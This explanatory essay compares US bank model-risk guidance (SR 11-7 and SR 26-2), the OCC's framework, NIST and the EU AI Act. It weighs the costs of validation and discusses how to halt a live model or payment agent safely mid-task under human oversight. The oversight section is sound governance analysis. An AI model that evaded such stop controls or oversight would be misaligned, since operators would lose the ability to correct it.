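A ranking by financial exposure leaves out people whose losses cost the bank nothing. The lender whose high interest rates doubled defaults while raising its profit would have little model risk by this measure. To catch such cases, a company has to add its own measure, such as how many people a model affects and how badly a mistake would hurt them.

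### What reviewers check

SR 26-2 calls the central control "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst may have the expertise and independence but lack the standing to get anyone to act on the report. OpenAI launched the new GPT-4o even though its testers felt that it was slightly off.

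Much of the challenge to a model takes place during validation, which has three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less suitable, so that the bank can adjust or rebuild it.

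The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows why outcomes analysis is not enough. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. A reviewer could have found this conceptual error by asking what the score was for, without knowing how the algorithm worked. This is why the guidance calls for development to start with a clear statement of purpose, so that reviewers can compare the model with something other than the training label.

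When a model has no theory that a reviewer could assess, SR 26-2 suggests measuring how the model reaches its outputs or comparing it with other models. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or training data, but it is still responsible for validating the model and can compare the outputs with its own records. University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model similarly.

Reviewers also depend on documentation. SR 11-7 required it to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how the model works, its limitations and its main assumptions. Records of earlier recommendations and exceptions let a new reviewer see whether anyone fixed a known flaw.

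Validation normally comes before a model's first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. An exception is reasonable when thieves have found a new method and the only defence is an untested model. But a team with a quarterly target is likely to see most of its launches as urgent, so someone outside the team should decide which ones qualify.

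The agencies acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They recommend that people who use a model's output learn its limitations and also draw on other information.

### What changed in April 2026

The replacement for SR 11-7 keeps much of the original, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It differs mainly in what it covers and how binding it is.

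| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
| Consequences | Any adverse consequence, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
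| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Depends on rigour and effectiveness, not on organisational structure |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model among the key changes. That definition would cover the fraud model in the typical bank system that Le Borgne and colleagues describe, but not the hand-written rules used alongside it, even though a bad rule can block just as many customers.

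SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, regulators can still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and sets no rules. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described the planned request in May as a sign that formal guidance was coming, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still listed it as planned on 9 July. The request does not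 appear to have come out by early December.

On 4 November the OCC (2026), acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for assessing what it now calls "super intelligence", which covers the technologies previously known as artificial intelligence. Under the framework, the risk of a use depends on its possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much power to act the bank has given the system, not on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers named owners, a complete inventory and authority to approve a system at each main stage, but creates no enforceable requirements.

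### Is the looser approach better?

The strongest argument for SR 26-2 is that reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and spends five working days a year reviewing each, or 5,000 days in total. If only 100 models are material, it could spend 30 days on each of those and one day on each of the others. The material models would get six times as much attention, and the total would fall to 3,900 days. In announcing the change, the OCC (2026) stressed reducing unnecessary burden and basing examinations on risk. RiskTemplate (2026) quotes the president of the American Bankers Association, who blamed the old guidance for uncertainty and for holding back innovation.

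Detailed rules for generative AI might also have gone out of date quickly. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepts that the speed of progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks still have to confront the risks.

Critics object mainly to what the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers are left to work out for themselves how to handle AI, especially agents. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because generative AI was barely in commercial use in 2021, so almost any later number would be a huge increase.

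Some politicians want closer supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, though those policies cover much more than model risk.

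Compliance with the old guidance on independence was easier to check. An examiner can find out in minutes whether a validator reports to the head of the trading desk, but has to repeat part of a review to judge whether it was rigorous. The old guidance also let reviewers tell a manager who pressed them to hurry that the regulator expected an independent review. SR 26-2 still says that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but a bank can now depart from its advice without criticism.

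Ranking models by importance is therefore easier to defend than relaxing independence. Excluding generative AI is harder to justify on grounds of risk, because the guidance itself lists complexity and uncertain assumptions as sources of risk. However, the agencies advise banks to apply their general risk management to anything the guidance excludes.

Supervisors are also filling some of the gaps informally. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group of state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many far too small to be the main audience of SR 26-2.

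### Rules outside American banking

The bank approach spread to other industries partly through a 2018 report by the Future of Privacy Forum and Immuta, which proposed that data scientists independent of a model's builders should validate it. Andrew Burt, who co-wrote the report and was then Immuta's chief privacy officer, explained the idea to Lorica (2018) in *Managing risk in machine learning models*. Successive "lines of defense" review a model during development, at validation and in later audits. Each includes data owners, data scientists, compliance staff and subject experts. Burt also recommended that a company define in advance what would count as failure for a model, and plan how to correct the model or pull it from production.

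This proposal keeps builders separate from validators, which SR 26-2 no longer requires, and adds people whom a purely statistical review would leave out. A compliance officer, for example, might ask whether the bank may lawfully use an input that a data scientist values only because it improves accuracy. But several review teams are expensive, and a small company may not have enough data scientists to separate the roles. It could hire an outside reviewer for its most important model and have colleagues from another team review the rest.

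NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (responsibilities and an inventory of systems), map (the setting and the people affected), measure (testing risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). It recommends that regular assessments include people other than the system's front-line developers, and that organisations be able to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The framework covers harm to people and the environment as well as to the organisation, so it can include harm to a resident or patient who never appears in a bank's accounts. Each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

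The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud, to manage risks throughout the system's life. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, so the Act does not guarantee an independent reviewer.

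The duty was due to apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. On 7 May 2026 the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament reached a political agreement to defer it to December 2027, according to *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not*. The agreement changes the law only after both institutions formally adopt it, so a company relying on the later date should confirm it in the published text.

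### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

An authorised person should always be able to stop an advanced model, even in the middle of a task. Reviewers who can block a launch are little help when a live model starts refusing every payment at three in the morning. A company can prepare for this by treating the model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. Companies already limit what a trusted employee can do alone, and can suspend that employee's access without first proving misconduct.

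The costs of the two possible mistakes support giving this power to someone who is on duty. In the earlier fraud example, a fault that declined every payment cost €5 million a day, or about €208,000 an hour. If an hour on hand-written rules costs €2,000 in extra fraud, stopping the model is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault exceeds:

€2,000 ÷ €208,000 ≈ 1%

Waiting three hours for a committee would cost about €625,000 if the fault were real. The engineer on call should therefore be able to stop the model alone and on slight evidence. Restarting it is less urgent, so the company can require the owner and an independent reviewer to agree first. The company should also protect engineers who stop a model that turns out to be working properly, because at a threshold of 1% most stops will be false alarms.

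An agent is harder to stop safely than a fraud model. If someone interrupts a payment agent after it has taken money from one account but before it has paid the money into another, the customer is worse off than if the transfer had finished. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". For a payment agent, this could mean finishing or reversing the current transfer and not starting another.

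People may also be too slow to stop a model. If someone needs a minute to notice a problem and react, an agent that makes 20 payments a second will make 1,200 in that time. The OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Approving everything soon becomes impossible, since 2,000 actions a day at one minute each would take 33 hours. A bank could require approval for large or irreversible payments, let the agent make small ones under supervision, and have software enforce a daily spending limit even when nobody is watching.

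### Paperwork, delay and reviewers who know less

A common objection is that these controls produce documents, not safety. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, approved the new risk model, which was faulty. SR 26-2 leaves internal auditors to evaluate whether a bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, but they too can end up just checking that forms were completed. A more direct test is to plant known faults in a few models and see how many the reviewers find. If they find seven out of ten, their detection rate is probably between 35% and 93%, which is a wide range but more than a completed form can show.

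Delaying a model costs money, and how much delay is worthwhile depends on what else protects the company. Take the retrained fraud model that would save €20,000 a year but had a 2% chance of a €5 million fault. Suppose a review takes ten days, costs €5,000 in staff time and finds half of such faults. Including the savings lost during the delay, the review costs about €5,550.

| | Without fast rollback | With rollback within an hour |
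|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a review | €100,000 | €4,200 |
| Loss the review prevents on average | €50,000 | €2,100 |
| Cost of the review | €5,550 | €5,550 |
| Net benefit | €44,450 | −€3,450 |

If the company can roll back within an hour, the review costs more than it saves on this fault. Review is therefore most valuable where a rollback would not help, as with Zillow's house purchases, or where the harm would go unnoticed, as with the hospital algorithm. Delaying a release for review can also hurt people if the new model is safer than the old one.

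Reviewers can make delay worse if the company blames them for every failure and gives them no credit for good launches, because their safest choice is then to block anything doubtful. To correct this, the company can record what it lost by holding back models that turned out to be sound, and judge reviewers on those mistakes as well as on the bad models they approved. It can also set a deadline after which a named executive has to decide and put the reasons in writing.

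Reviewers can challenge a model even though its developers usually know more about it, because many of the worst errors come from the model's purpose and use. Steven Touw, Immuta's co-founder, told Lorica that a company can explain what data went into a model and what problem it was meant to solve without explaining every neuron. Obermeyer and colleagues did not build the hospital algorithm, but they used medical records to compare its score with patients' health.

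Independent reviewers achieve less when they have no new information. The doctors who chose patients from the same algorithm's list did not build it either, and they corrected little of its bias. A company should therefore give reviewers data that the developers did not use, or have them build a simple rival model and investigate the cases where the two models disagree. Developers remain responsible for technical faults deep in a pipeline, and automated release checks guard against those faults better than a reviewer who reads the documentation.

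### Do these controls reduce failures?

There is little direct evidence that stronger controls reduce model failures. The agencies based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and neither version of the guidance cites a comparison of model failures at banks with stronger and weaker controls. NIST left evaluations of its framework's effectiveness for future work. The EU's duty is too new to have a track record.

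The closest evidence concerns banks' risk management as a whole. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

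This supports the idea that reviewers need standing as well as skill. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and lend carefully, so the officers may be responsible for only part of the result. The study also measured losses across whole banks, so its results may not apply to a recommendation model or a chatbot.

After Obermeyer and colleagues challenged the hospital algorithm's label, the manufacturer helped to correct it. JPMorgan's review group, however, did not prevent the London Whale losses. Such cases don't establish how often challenges work, and a challenge that prevents a failure rarely makes the news.

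Simple counts of incidents would not settle the question, because a company with good reviewers will find and record more problems than one that does not look. A fairer comparison would count losses that come to light with or without review, such as customer refunds and large write-downs. Researchers could compare model losses at banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, before and after April 2026. They would need records that banks and their supervisors mostly keep confidential. Any difference might also be small, because even the larger banks are now free to depart from the guidance.
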